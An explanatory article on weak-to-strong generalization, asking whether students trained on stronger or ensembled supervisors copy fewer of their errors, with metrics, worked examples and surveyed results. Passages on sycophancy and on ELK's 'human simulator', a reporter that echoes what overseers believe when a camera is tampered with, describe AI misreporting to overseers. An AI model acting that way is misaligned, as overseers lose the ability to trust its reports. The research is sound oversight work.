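# Do Stronger or Ensembled Supervisors Make Students Copy Fewer Supervisor Errors?

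## What does it mean for a student to copy its supervisor's errors?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model trains on a weaker model's answers and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. It matters because most training needs labels, the answers a model should learn to give, and whoever supplies them makes mistakes. Crowd workers misread questions, and small models are cheap annotators but often inaccurate. If AI systems come to surpass their overseers at some task, the overseers' judgements will be the flawed labels. The supervisor is the person, model or group that supplies the labels. The student is the model that trains on them, and it is usually the more capable of the two.

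A student can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on, but nothing in ordinary training pushes it to be. The training loss (the penalty that training reduces) falls just as much when the student's answer moves towards a wrong label as when it moves towards a correct one. So the student may learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task, or only the task.

Developers can try to improve the supervisor by combining the answers of several supervisors (ensembling), giving the supervisor an AI assistant, or training a series of increasingly large models, each on the previous model's labels. Any of these may produce more accurate labels, but it is much less clear whether the student then copies fewer of the remaining mistakes or just imitates a more complicated supervisor.

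### The experiment with three models

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). A small language model stands in for the human overseer, and a large one stands in for the superhuman system. The experiment has three steps.

1. Make a weak supervisor. The experimenters finetune a small pretrained model on correct labels, which means that they train it further on one task, and then collect its answers on examples that it has not seen.
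2. Train a strong student. They finetune a large pretrained model on the small model's answers, right and wrong alike.
3. Train the same large model on correct labels. This truth-trained student serves as the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when nobody misleads it.

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping related examples, such as several about the same question, in the same half. They trained the supervisor on one half and used it to label the other. The labels were probabilities, so they included the supervisor's confidence. The researchers also stored the supervisor's answers on the test set, where the correct answers were known. These answers are needed to check whether the student gets the same items wrong as its supervisor.

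They ran the experiment on 22 language classification datasets, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. On reward modelling, the typical figure was closer to a tenth. Those models are now old, but the method was still in use in 2025, when *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* described the same three steps and the same score before proposing a new training method.

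The truth-trained student can exist only where somebody has the correct answers, and Burns and colleagues acknowledged that nobody will have them for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. Researchers therefore have to study copying on tasks that people can already grade and hope that the pattern carries over to tasks they can't.

### The task, or the supervisor's answers

Suppose a supervisor's labels are right 70% of the time. A student could fit those labels well in at least two ways. It could learn the task and treat the other 30% as noise, or it could simulate the supervisor, which means learning to predict the supervisor's answers, including its errors.

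Burns and colleagues pointed out that with unlimited data, plain training on the supervisor's labels should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly, because no function matches those labels better than the supervisor itself. In practice, the student may not imitate perfectly, because real training stops early and a large pretrained model may already represent the task well, so that the labels only have to draw out that representation. Earlier theoretical work on alignment called the bad outcome a "human simulator", a model that outputs what a human would say instead of its own best prediction.

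A student can learn to copy a supervisor's systematic errors, which follow some rule in the input. If a supervisor marks long answers as correct regardless of content, for example, the student can learn that rule and apply it to questions it has never seen. Random errors, such as an annotator's slip of the finger, have no connection with the input. The student can at most memorise them on the training examples, and what it memorises doesn't carry over to a fresh test set. Copied errors on new items are therefore mostly systematic.

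Whether an error is systematic depends on the student, though. A supervisor's mistakes may follow a rule that the student cannot represent, and for that student they might as well be random. Burns and colleagues noted a related limit of their own setup. There was no particular reason for their large models to have features that predict a small model's mistakes, whereas a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing would probably be very good at predicting human mistakes.

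That gives two hypotheses about the effect of strengthening a supervisor. The first is that the student copies fewer mistakes, because ensembling or assistance removes some of them and perhaps makes the rest too hard to simulate, so the student learns to do the task instead. The second is that the student still predicts its supervisor's answers, only now the supervisor is a committee or a person with an assistant.

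The two hypotheses can both be true. A perfect simulator of a supervisor with 200 errors copies fewer mistakes than a perfect simulator of a supervisor with 300. But experiments struggle to separate the hypotheses because they predict the same thing on most of the test set. Wherever the strengthened supervisor is right, a student that knows the truth and a student that simulates the supervisor give the same answer. They differ only on the supervisor's mistakes, and a stronger supervisor makes fewer of them. Both hypotheses also predict a more accurate student, so a gain in accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

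### Four measures

The usual score in this literature is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) ÷ (truth-trained accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Computing PGR requires only three accuracies. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had seen correct labels, a PGR of 0 means it did only as well as its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

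Agreement needs the answers of student and supervisor side by side, but no answer key:

Agreement = test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer ÷ all test items

The repeat rate restricts the comparison to the items that the supervisor gets wrong:

Repeat rate = supervisor mistakes on which the student gives the same wrong answer ÷ all supervisor mistakes

Excess copying then takes away the mistakes that the student would probably have made anyway:

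Excess copying = repeat rate − (supervisor mistakes on which the truth-trained student gives the same wrong answer ÷ all supervisor mistakes)

The subtraction matters because some questions are so hard that the large model gets them wrong even after training on correct labels. If it also gets them wrong after training on a supervisor's flawed labels, there is little reason to blame the supervisor. The errors of interest are supervisor-specific errors, which this supervisor makes and a truth-trained student would not. A student with zero excess copying repeats no more of its supervisor's errors than it would have made after training on correct labels. Two training runs on the same correct labels will not fail on exactly the same items, so averaging several truth-trained runs gives a steadier baseline than using a single run.

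Excess copying is not a standard score, but other researchers have used parts of it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted test items into four groups by whether the supervisor was right and whether the truth-trained student was right. They then measured the weak-to-strong student's accuracy in each group, averaged over 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models. They did this to find where the student's gains came from, but their results also measure copying. Each task has two possible answers, so when the supervisor is wrong and the truth-trained student is right, every item the weak-to-strong student misses is a repeated supervisor-specific error. The error rate in that group is therefore a repeat rate that excludes questions the truth-trained student got wrong.

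*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different baseline, the student's own error rate before training. It studies distillation, where a student learns from a larger teacher rather than a weaker supervisor. The teachers were given a planted error, a mistake that experimenters build into a supervisor so that they can trace it. They were finetuned to end a list of eight items one item early in about a fifth of their outputs. The student's rate of ending lists early before training was then subtracted from its rate afterward. This measures one type of error directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. In one experiment, a student trained by a clean teacher, which lacked the planted error, did not start ending lists early. Subtracting the starting rate accounts for habits the student already had. A truth-trained baseline also accounts for what the student would have picked up from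 training on the task itself, so it is the better control for ordinary mistakes that nobody planted.

### Why accuracy cannot stand in for copying

Most papers on strengthened supervisors report accuracy, but a more accurate student has not necessarily copied fewer of its supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor gets 300 of 1,000 items wrong, and two students each get 220 wrong. One student repeats 180 of the supervisor's mistakes and adds 40 of its own, while the other repeats 60 and adds 160. Both have an accuracy of 78%, and if they share a ceiling they have the same PGR, but their repeat rates are 60% (180/300) and 20% (60/300).

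The supervisor's accuracy is no better a guide. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with identical error rates by flipping correct labels at random, on the longest questions, or on the questions that a student trained on true labels had answered correctly with the most confidence. Students trained on these sets differed widely in PGR.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a version of this for a simplified student, one whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels. Write the supervisor's answers as the truth plus an error e. Then divide e into a part that lies within the range of functions the student can represent, e_in, and a part that lies outside it, e_out. In the main case that they treat, where the student's predictions are the closest fit to the labels that it can represent, the mean squared errors come out as

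supervisor's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student's error = A + ‖e_in‖²

where A is the error that the student would have even with correct labels. The student inherits e_in in full and filters out e_out completely. The supervisor's overall error fixes only the sum of the two parts, and the student's depends on how that sum divides. Li and Cai give a small example with several supervisors in which their average squared error is 5 in both of two imagined worlds, yet the student ends up with an error of 3 in one world and 6 in the other.

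The result is a proof about squared error and linear learners. It does not count copied mistakes, and Li and Cai note that finetuning a nonlinear model breaks the assumption. Still, the mechanism seems to be the right one to have in mind. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds much the same division for high-dimensional linear regression, where the student inherits the supervisor's error one-to-one within what it has learned and suppresses the rest. Ensembling might therefore remove only errors that the student would have filtered out anyway, in which case the supervisor would improve but the student would inherit the same errors as before.

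### What agreement picks up

Agreement seems to measure copying more directly, because it compares the student's answers with the supervisor's rather than comparing their scores. A student can beat its supervisor only on items where their answers differ, so its gain in accuracy can't exceed the share of items on which they disagree. At 100% agreement, the student has the same accuracy as its supervisor, and PGR is zero. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a more general bound of this type for models that output probabilities, in which the student's improvement is at most on the order of the square root of its divergence from the supervisor.

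But agreement also rises with accuracy, because two models that are both right will agree whether or not either has trained on the other's answers. Goel and colleagues illustrate this with models whose mistakes are independent. Two such models agree by chance on at least 81% of items if each is 90% accurate, and on at least 25% if each is 50% accurate. Strengthening a supervisor will probably make both it and its student more accurate, so their agreement would rise even if the student had stopped imitating it.

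Tasks with only two answers add a further problem, because there is only one way to be wrong. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into separate items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, which the model marks as correct or incorrect. If the supervisor misjudges an item because it lacks information about an enzyme, and the student misjudges it because the wording is ambiguous, both give the same wrong answer and the item counts as a repeated mistake.

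With four options and equally likely wrong answers, two unrelated mistakes would match only about a third of the time, so a match would be better evidence of copying than it is with two options. It still wouldn't be proof, because some wrong answers are likely for any model, including the student trained on the truth, so the baseline is still needed. Even with many options, the measure has to compare which wrong answer each model gave. Goel and colleagues criticise an older score, error consistency, because it treats two models that are always wrong in different ways as perfectly similar. Their replacement separates different mistakes from identical ones, but this doesn't help on two-answer tasks, where two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

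The two-answer format does have one convenience. When there are only two answers, every disagreement means that exactly one of the two models is wrong. Adding the supervisor's error rate to the student's therefore counts each disagreement once and each joint mistake twice, which gives

Repeat rate = (supervisor error rate + student error rate − disagreement rate) ÷ (2 × supervisor error rate)

On a two-answer task, a reader can therefore calculate the repeat rate from the two accuracies and the agreement figure, even if the paper doesn't report it. These figures aren't enough to calculate excess copying, which requires the truth-trained student's answers on the supervisor's mistakes, and summaries rarely include those. Burns and colleagues measured agreement on the supervisor's mistakes item by item and found that their students imitate some of them, but their plot doesn't include a truth-trained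 student for comparison.

### A worked example

A student can repeat fewer of its supervisor's errors but a larger share of them. Suppose a supervisor gets 300 questions wrong on a hypothetical test of 1,000 two-answer questions. Its student repeats 180 of those errors (60%), and a student trained on the true answers makes 60 of them (20%). A stronger version of the supervisor gets 200 questions wrong. A new student trained on its labels repeats 140 of those errors (70%), and the student trained on the true answers makes 60 of them (30%).

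To calculate agreement and PGR, we also assume that each student, including the truth-trained one, gets another 40 items wrong that the supervisor it is compared with gets right. The truth-trained student then makes 100 mistakes in total, regardless of the supervisor.

| | Original supervisor | Strengthened supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mistakes | 300 | 200 |
| Repeated by its student | 180 | 140 |
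| Also made by the truth-trained student | 60 | 60 |
| Excess copied items | 120 | 80 |
| Repeat rate | 60% | 70% |
| Excess copying | 40 points | 40 points |
| Student accuracy | 78% | 82% |
| Agreement | 84% | 90% |
| PGR | 40% | 20% |

The student of the strengthened supervisor copied fewer errors than the earlier student, but a larger share of its supervisor's errors. The excess fell from 120 items to 80, which is better for anyone who has to use the student. But the student repeated seven of every ten of its supervisor's mistakes, compared with six in ten for the earlier student.

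Part of that rise comes from the mix of questions. Strengthening the supervisor removed 100 of its mistakes, but the number it shared with the truth-trained student stayed at 60, so shared mistakes rose from 20% to 30% of the total. Subtracting these percentages from the copying rates leaves excess copying at 40 points both before and after. By this measure, the student's tendency to follow its supervisor did not change, but it had fewer wrong answers to follow, and both hypotheses hold.

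Whether the excess stays flat at 40 points depends on the denominator. Dividing it by the supervisor-specific errors alone gives 120 out of 240 (50%) before strengthening and 80 out of 140 (57%) after. By this measure, the student imitates its supervisor slightly more after strengthening. Goel and colleagues normalise similarly, dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The conclusion of an experiment that reports only one of these figures could depend on which one it chose, so the raw counts are worth asking for.

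The fall in PGR may be the most surprising line, since the student's accuracy went up by four points. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes PGR in terms of errors instead of accuracies, and a small rearrangement of that form shows what happened:

1 − PGR = (student error − truth-trained error) ÷ (supervisor error − truth-trained error)

The fraction divides the student's distance from the ceiling by the supervisor's. In the example, the student's distance shrank by a third, from 12 points to 8, while the supervisor's shrank by half, from 20 points to 10. PGR falls whenever the supervisor's distance shrinks by a larger proportion than the student's, even if the student improves.

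This also happens in real experiments. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), ensembling raised the supervisor's accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9% while the largest student stayed at 68.2%. This turns a positive PGR into a negative one for any ceiling above the ensembled supervisor's accuracy. The paper reported accuracy but not copied errors. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, however, PGR generally rose as the supervisor got larger. A change in PGR after strengthening the supervisor is therefore hard to interpret without the supervisor, student and ceiling accuracies, and even those don't show which mistakes the student kept.

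## Which errors does a student copy from a single supervisor?

Strengthening a supervisor can reduce copying only if it removes mistakes that the student would otherwise have copied. Experiments with a single supervisor suggest that students tend to copy the mistakes they can predict from the question. They often copy more of these mistakes when training runs longer or the supervisor labels more data.

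### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues scored their students against the correct answers throughout training. For reward modelling, they trained the students for one epoch, a single pass through the data. Students only a little larger than their supervisor usually kept improving to the end. Much larger students often became more accurate at first, then less accurate well before the epoch was over.

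Memorising examples can't explain the fall in accuracy, because the student sees each example only once in an epoch. More likely, the student learned something about how the supervisor goes wrong and applied it to unfamiliar questions. The fall alone doesn't prove this, since the new mistakes could be the student's own. But Burns and colleagues also tracked the student's agreement with the supervisor during training on three language datasets, and found that the student often learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later.

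One estimate of how much PGR a student loses by learning its supervisor's errors comes from stopping training at the best possible moment, as judged by the correct answers. Compared with training to the end, this raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and about 15 points on the language tasks. A developer without the correct answers can instead stop when the student best matches the supervisor's labels on held-out questions, but on the language tasks this left PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the best moment. The supervisor's labels are a poor guide because a student that is learning the supervisor's errors still gets better at matching those labels.

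### Larger students repeat fewer mistakes

With ordinary training, agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. That is enough to show that the student repeats some mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 84%. Even if the student matched every one of the correct answers, that would account for only 70 points of agreement, so on at least 14% of items both must be wrong. In general,

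Repeat rate ≥ (agreement − supervisor accuracy) ÷ supervisor error rate

which here gives at least 14/30, or 47%. Some of those could be questions that a truth-trained student would also miss.

Burns and colleagues then looked only at the items the supervisor got wrong. Larger students repeated a smaller share of these errors than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to imitate. They suggested that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited finetuning data.

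Larger students may repeat fewer mistakes partly because they are more accurate. On a two-answer task, a student that doesn't repeat a mistake has answered correctly, and larger models answer more questions correctly whatever labels they train on. The repeat rate would presumably also fall with size for students trained on true labels, so the trend doesn't clearly show that larger students have a weaker tendency to imitate. Agreement with the supervisor also fell with size on chess, where many moves are possible, but that figure covers all puzzles, not just those the supervisor got wrong.

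A student's pretraining matters as well as its size. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained students from copies of two open language models saved at successive points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each student was trained on a much smaller model's labels for tasks about the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot replies. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia copies failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones beat it, and the gain then levelled off. How well a simple linear classifier could read the answer from a copy's internal activations predicted the student's performance quite closely (an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data).

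The experiment measured accuracy, not copied errors, but it fits the idea that a student copies fewer of its supervisor's mistakes when it already represents the task well. A student without that preparation has nothing better to learn from than the labels.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

Burns and colleagues reduced copying without touching the supervisor at all. They changed the student's training loss so that it also rewards the student for trusting its own answers:

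L = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own hardened answer)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for how far the student's probabilities are from a target. "Hardened" means that the student's current probability is converted to 0 or 1. The cut-off moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as 1, which suits tasks with two equally common answers. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

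The student in effect trains on a blend of the supervisor's label and its own hardened answer, with weight α on its own. Suppose the supervisor gives a candidate answer a 20% chance of being correct, while the student gives it 90%, which hardens to 1. With α at 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the supervisor lowers the student's confidence but doesn't reverse its answer. Once α reaches 0.5, no label can move the target to the other side of 0.5 from the student's hardened answer. The supervisor's labels therefore have most of their influence early in training, before α reaches that level. After that, they can overturn an answer only gradually, by lowering the student's confidence until it falls below the cut-off for hardening to 1.

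With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced agreement between student and supervisor, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, so the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on.

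This comparison is better evidence about copying than the trend with size. The two training methods share the same student model, supervisor and test items, so one truth-trained student can serve as the baseline for both. Subtracting that baseline from both repeat rates leaves the difference between them unchanged, so any fall in the repeat rate is an equal fall in excess copying.

The loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm on some datasets, such as those where larger models did worse even with correct labels. It also protects the student's own errors as much as its correct answers. Most other ways of keeping the student from fitting the labels so closely, such as stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank finetuning, did not help significantly. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists reverse KL and f-divergence losses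 among later proposals for making students more tolerant of noise.

The research group EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment on 25 language datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. Every model scored almost perfectly on four of the datasets. On the other 21, the student always beat its supervisor. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of those 21, which is only weak evidence of a typical benefit (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). EleutherAI pointed out that the original results also show little effect for models of about this size, so this isn't a failed replication of the large gain.

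EleutherAI also tried to clean the labels. In one method, the student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy trained on the new labels. In the other, EleutherAI applied simple classifiers to the student's activations and dropped the 10% of labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions. Neither method consistently improved the scores. Those scores were performance gap recovered (PGR), calculated from how well each model ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, so they don't show whether the students copied fewer errors.

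### Predictable errors against random ones

The experiments so far varied the student, but those in Appendix E of Burns and colleagues' paper varied the errors. The first set there comes closest to isolating what about an error makes a student copy it.

One experiment used the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The supervisor was a linear probe, a simple classifier, that could use only the first k of these features. It learned from 10,000 examples and then labeled another 13,000. The student was a probe that could use all the features, so it can reproduce the supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, by giving the extra features zero weight.

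They compared three kinds of labels:

1. **The probe's own labels.** The student barely improved on its supervisor. Agreement was well above the supervisor's accuracy, so the student was learning the errors. It stayed below 100%, probably because the data were finite and the training included a light penalty on large weights.
2. **Correct labels with random flips.** The researchers flipped as many labels as the probe had got wrong, so the accuracy of the labels was the same as before. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels.
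3. **The probe's labels with random flips on top.** The supervisor here was a probe on 300 features, and the researchers added varying amounts of noise to its labels. The student returned to roughly the accuracy of the 300-feature probe.

The third result matters most for making a supervisor harder to imitate. The student averaged out the random flips but kept the probe's predictable errors, so it learned the probe's original labels rather than the true ones. On the language tasks, adding random noise to real weak labels didn't improve final performance either.

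The setup is very simple, and a linear probe has no pretrained ability to answer science questions beyond the features it receives. A large language model might copy fewer predictable errors because the task is already easy for it.

### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

Burns and colleagues therefore went back to finetuning language models, using the label sets with equal error rates mentioned earlier. Each dataset had six label sets, one from a real weak model and five made by flipping correct labels.

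| Label set | Which labels are wrong | Would a truth-trained student make the same mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those a small model gets wrong | Sometimes |
| Random | Any | Only by chance |
| Longest | Those of the longest questions | No more than it usually errs on long questions |
| Shortest | Those of the shortest questions | No more than it usually errs on short questions |
| Unconfident | Those the truth-trained student is least sure about | Often |
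| Confidently correct | Those it gets right with most confidence | Almost never |

The last column is an inference from how the researchers built the sets. A student that repeats many "unconfident" errors may have copied few of them, but nearly every error in the "confidently correct" set is specific to the supervisor.

Like PGR, the training curves differed between the sets of errors. When the errors came from a real weak model, students often learned the task first and then began to learn the errors, though the confidence loss reduced this later effect. When the errors followed a very simple rule, being wrong on the longest questions, students began to learn them much sooner. When the errors were random, students often did not start learning them at all, and accuracy improved throughout training.

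Burns and colleagues warned against reading too much into the good results with random errors. Researchers can easily choose errors that students ignore, but human errors probably aren't like that.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

In another test, Burns and colleagues kept the weak supervisor's errors the same and changed only how easy they were to predict. They added a sentence to every prompt giving the supervisor's verdict ("correct" or "incorrect") and asking the student what it thought. The student could then imitate the supervisor just by copying the verdict from the prompt.

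The student's gain over the supervisor almost disappeared. With ordinary training, average PGR was 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046, compared with around 0.8, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

The supervisor was as accurate as before and made mistakes on the same questions, but those mistakes were easier to predict. This suggests that students usually beat their supervisors partly because small models' mistakes are hard to predict. The test is extreme, since no real supervisor prints its answer next to the question. But a future model that is already good at predicting human mistakes might copy them without a printed answer. If so, experiments with small models as supervisors understate how much a future student would copy human mistakes.

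### Uniform noise and input-dependent noise

Research on noisy labels distinguishes uniform noise, which is equally likely to affect any example, from input-dependent noise, which is more likely on some examples than others. Burns and colleagues put supervisor errors in the second category and described them as much harder to deal with.

Suppose a student with plenty of data groups together questions it can't tell apart, and gives every question in a group that group's most common label. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, about 70% of the labels in each group are right, so the student answers every question correctly. If the wrong 30% are instead the labels on all the long questions, the student gets every long question wrong, because none of them has a correct label.

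When there are two possible answers, the student copies an error if the supervisor mislabels more than half of a group of similar questions. It may then also give the wrong answer to questions in that group that the supervisor got right. If the supervisor mislabels less than half, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones and the student doesn't copy the errors. Real networks don't sort questions this neatly, but the calculation explains why the overall error rate is a poor guide to which errors a student copies. It also shows how a more capable student can copy more errors, because drawing finer distinctions lets it form smaller groups. With enough data, it could learn increasingly specific mistakes.

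Timing matters because networks usually learn regular patterns before exceptions. Examples that share a pattern push the model's weights in similar directions, so the model fits them faster than exceptions, which each push in a different direction. If the task is the regular pattern and the supervisor's mistakes are the exceptions, the student will learn the task before it learns the mistakes. The curves for real weak models match this account. When the mistakes follow an even simpler rule than the task does, as with question length, the period between the two may be very short.

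Human feedback has errors of this simple kind. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear. If raters reward agreement, a student can reduce its loss on many examples by learning the simple habit of agreeing. The paper proposes describing the evaluator and its flaws to the student during training, then describing an ideal evaluator when the student is in use. The hope is that the student will associate this habit with the flawed evaluator and drop it when the description changes.

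More data of the same kind won't remove a systematic bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its statistical framework, brief training on biased weak labels doesn't produce an estimate that approaches the truth as the data grow.

### More labels can mean more copying

More supervisor labels can make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which the student and supervisor have the same capacity and training rule. The supervisor learns from noisy data, then labels m new examples. The student trains on these examples until it fits the labels exactly.

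When the student has fewer training examples than parameters, many solutions fit the supervisor's labels. Training selects the smallest one, which keeps only part of what the supervisor learned. Whether the student keeps more of the signal or more of the noise depends on the number of labels, m. With too few labels, it misses too much of the signal, and with too many, it takes on the supervisor's noise. Once there are as many independent examples as parameters, the student reproduces the supervisor exactly.

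The range of m in which the student wins depends on the noise and on how quickly the variance of the data falls off from one direction to the next. It can be one interval, two separate intervals, or every value below the number of parameters. In a second model, where the student has more features than its supervisor, extra labels sometimes help. They help when the student's number of features is the limiting factor, because that number then limits how much of the supervisor's error the student copies, and extra labels only make the estimate less variable.

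These results concern squared error in simplified models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi report that Busbridge and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models in 2025. Beyond some point, more supervisor-labelled examples made the student overfit to its supervisor and pushed the gain towards zero, even when the capability gap was large.

EleutherAI offers an intuition that fits this. The labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's way of answering than for the truth, but pretraining has already biased the student toward the truth. A few thousand labels may not be enough to overcome that bias, but a few million might be.

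Longer training can have a similar effect. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, a student that started close to the truth quickly overtook its supervisor, and then drifted slowly back towards the supervisor's level over 2,000 steps. A student that started far from the truth never overtook it. Their theory gives an upper bound on the student's remaining error, and part of that bound doesn't shrink with training:

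2φ² ÷ μ²

Here φ limits how much the supervisor's bias can distort the direction of training, and μ describes how strongly the task itself pulls the student towards the truth. Doubling the bias quadruples this term. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a related result for a small neural network. They guarantee the student's accuracy only up to a level that depends partly on the supervisor's errors.

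A comparison between supervisors can therefore mislead if one supervisor labels more data or its student trains for longer. For example, an ensemble's student may copy fewer errors only because it saw fewer labels.

### When the supervisor relies on the background

Spurious correlations are a well-studied source of systematic error. A model that sees cows mostly on grass may learn to recognise grass instead, and then miss the few cows that stand on sand. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) asked what happens when such a model supervises a stronger one.

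Their theory uses linear regression, with a student whose features separate the object from the background better than the supervisor's do. Let a be the share of minority examples in the supervisor's training data, b the share in the data that it labels for the student, and t the share in the test. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student sees plenty of labels, the errors are proportional to

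supervisor: p + (t − a)² × D

student: 1 + (b − a)² × D

where D measures how far apart the supervisor's features place the two groups, and p, which is at least 2, grows with the number of features that the supervisor spends on the background.

If a and b are equal, the student's second term vanishes and the student always has a lower error than the supervisor. Roughly, the supervisor's errors about the background cancel out on the mix of examples it trained on. On a different mix they lean in one direction, and the student learns that bias. Liu and colleagues give the case of a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and a balanced test (t = 0.5). The supervisor's error is then p + 0.01D and the student's is 1 + 0.09D, so the student does worse whenever D exceeds 12.5 × (p − 1), however many extra labels it gets.

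The experiments used five pretrained vision models and four image datasets with spurious correlations, such as between background and bird type or between age and gender. When the supervisor had trained on skewed data, the student gained most from data with the same skew, and the gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced. The supervisor and the test stayed the same, so the smaller gain meant that the student itself was getting worse. Balanced data normally help against spurious correlations, but here they seem to have hurt because a biased supervisor is most likely to mislabel the extra minority images. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, more minority images helped the student.

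Their remedy, like the confidence loss, changes only the student. After normal training they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on those with generalised cross-entropy, a loss that Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018 for noisy labels:

L = (1 − p^q) ÷ q

Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, the loss multiplies each example's gradient by p^q, where p is the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label and q lies between 0 and 1. Labels to which the student gives low probability therefore count for less. This loss improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On the Waterbirds dataset, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21% in relative terms.

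Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on their own tasks and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. The selection step may explain some of the difference. When a supervisor trained on skewed data labelled balanced data, selection mattered more than the loss. Selection tended to drop minority images, which moved the mix back towards that of the supervisor's training data. Liu and colleagues didn't count copied errors, but accuracy on the worst group is a closer proxy for them than average accuracy, because in that group the background points to the wrong answer.

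A student that copies an error may still represent the correct answer internally. Burns and colleagues finetuned students on weak labels, then trained a linear probe on the students' activations using correct labels. The probe averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for a probe on the model before finetuning and 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. Finetuning on flawed labels therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the activations, even though the students' own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's.

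### Copied or averaged away

Random errors are the ones a student averages away most reliably, provided it has enough data and most labels are correct. It copies errors that follow a simple rule, and does so early in training. The mistakes of a real weak model fall between these two cases. A well-pretrained student ignores many of them at first, but copies more with longer training, more labels or an easier way to predict the supervisor.

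According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), one theoretical framework from 2024 establishes weak-to-strong generalization for students that cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes, and other theoretical work ties the size of the gain to how poorly the student fits the supervisor. But a student may also fail to fit something the supervisor got right.

Li and Cai construct an example in which the supervisor's answers contain a component v that the student can't represent, so the student drops it. In one case, v is part of the truth, and dropping it raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. In the other, the truth has the opposite sign, v is part of the supervisor's error, and dropping it lowers the squared error from 11.25 to 8.25. The inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are identical in both cases, so without some correct labels, nobody can tell whether a student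 that disagrees with its supervisor has dropped an error or part of the truth.

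## Why might a stronger supervisor be harder to imitate, and why might that not help?

A student that simulates its supervisor has to predict what the supervisor would say. That may take little computation when the supervisor is one hurried annotator, but a lot when it is a committee or an expert who spends an hour with an AI assistant. A student that can already produce the correct answer might then need less computation to give it than to simulate the supervisor. If so, strengthening a supervisor would both leave fewer errors to copy and make the student less likely to copy those that remain.

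### A diamond, a camera and two students

The idea comes from a thought experiment by the Alignment Research Center. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what a security camera will show. Another, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on their own answers, so they are the supervisor and the reporter is the student.

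In some plans, the diamond is stolen and the camera is tampered with, so people who watch the video still see a diamond. The predictor has to track both the theft and the tampering to predict the video correctly. The reporter could learn to answer questions in either of two ways. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the video. The simulator fits the labels better whenever people make mistakes, because it makes the same ones.

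Christiano and colleagues examined better supervisors and penalties on costly students as separate strategies, and found counterexamples to both. Their practical advice combines them, and adds training questions that are as demanding as possible for a simulator but easy for a student that knows what happened. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Training favours students that are simple or that need little computation.
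2. A supervisor that reasons more costs more to simulate.
3. The student can get at the truth cheaply, and the cost of reporting it doesn't rise with the supervisor's effort.
4. The supervisor is right often enough that a truthful student loses little by disagreeing with it.

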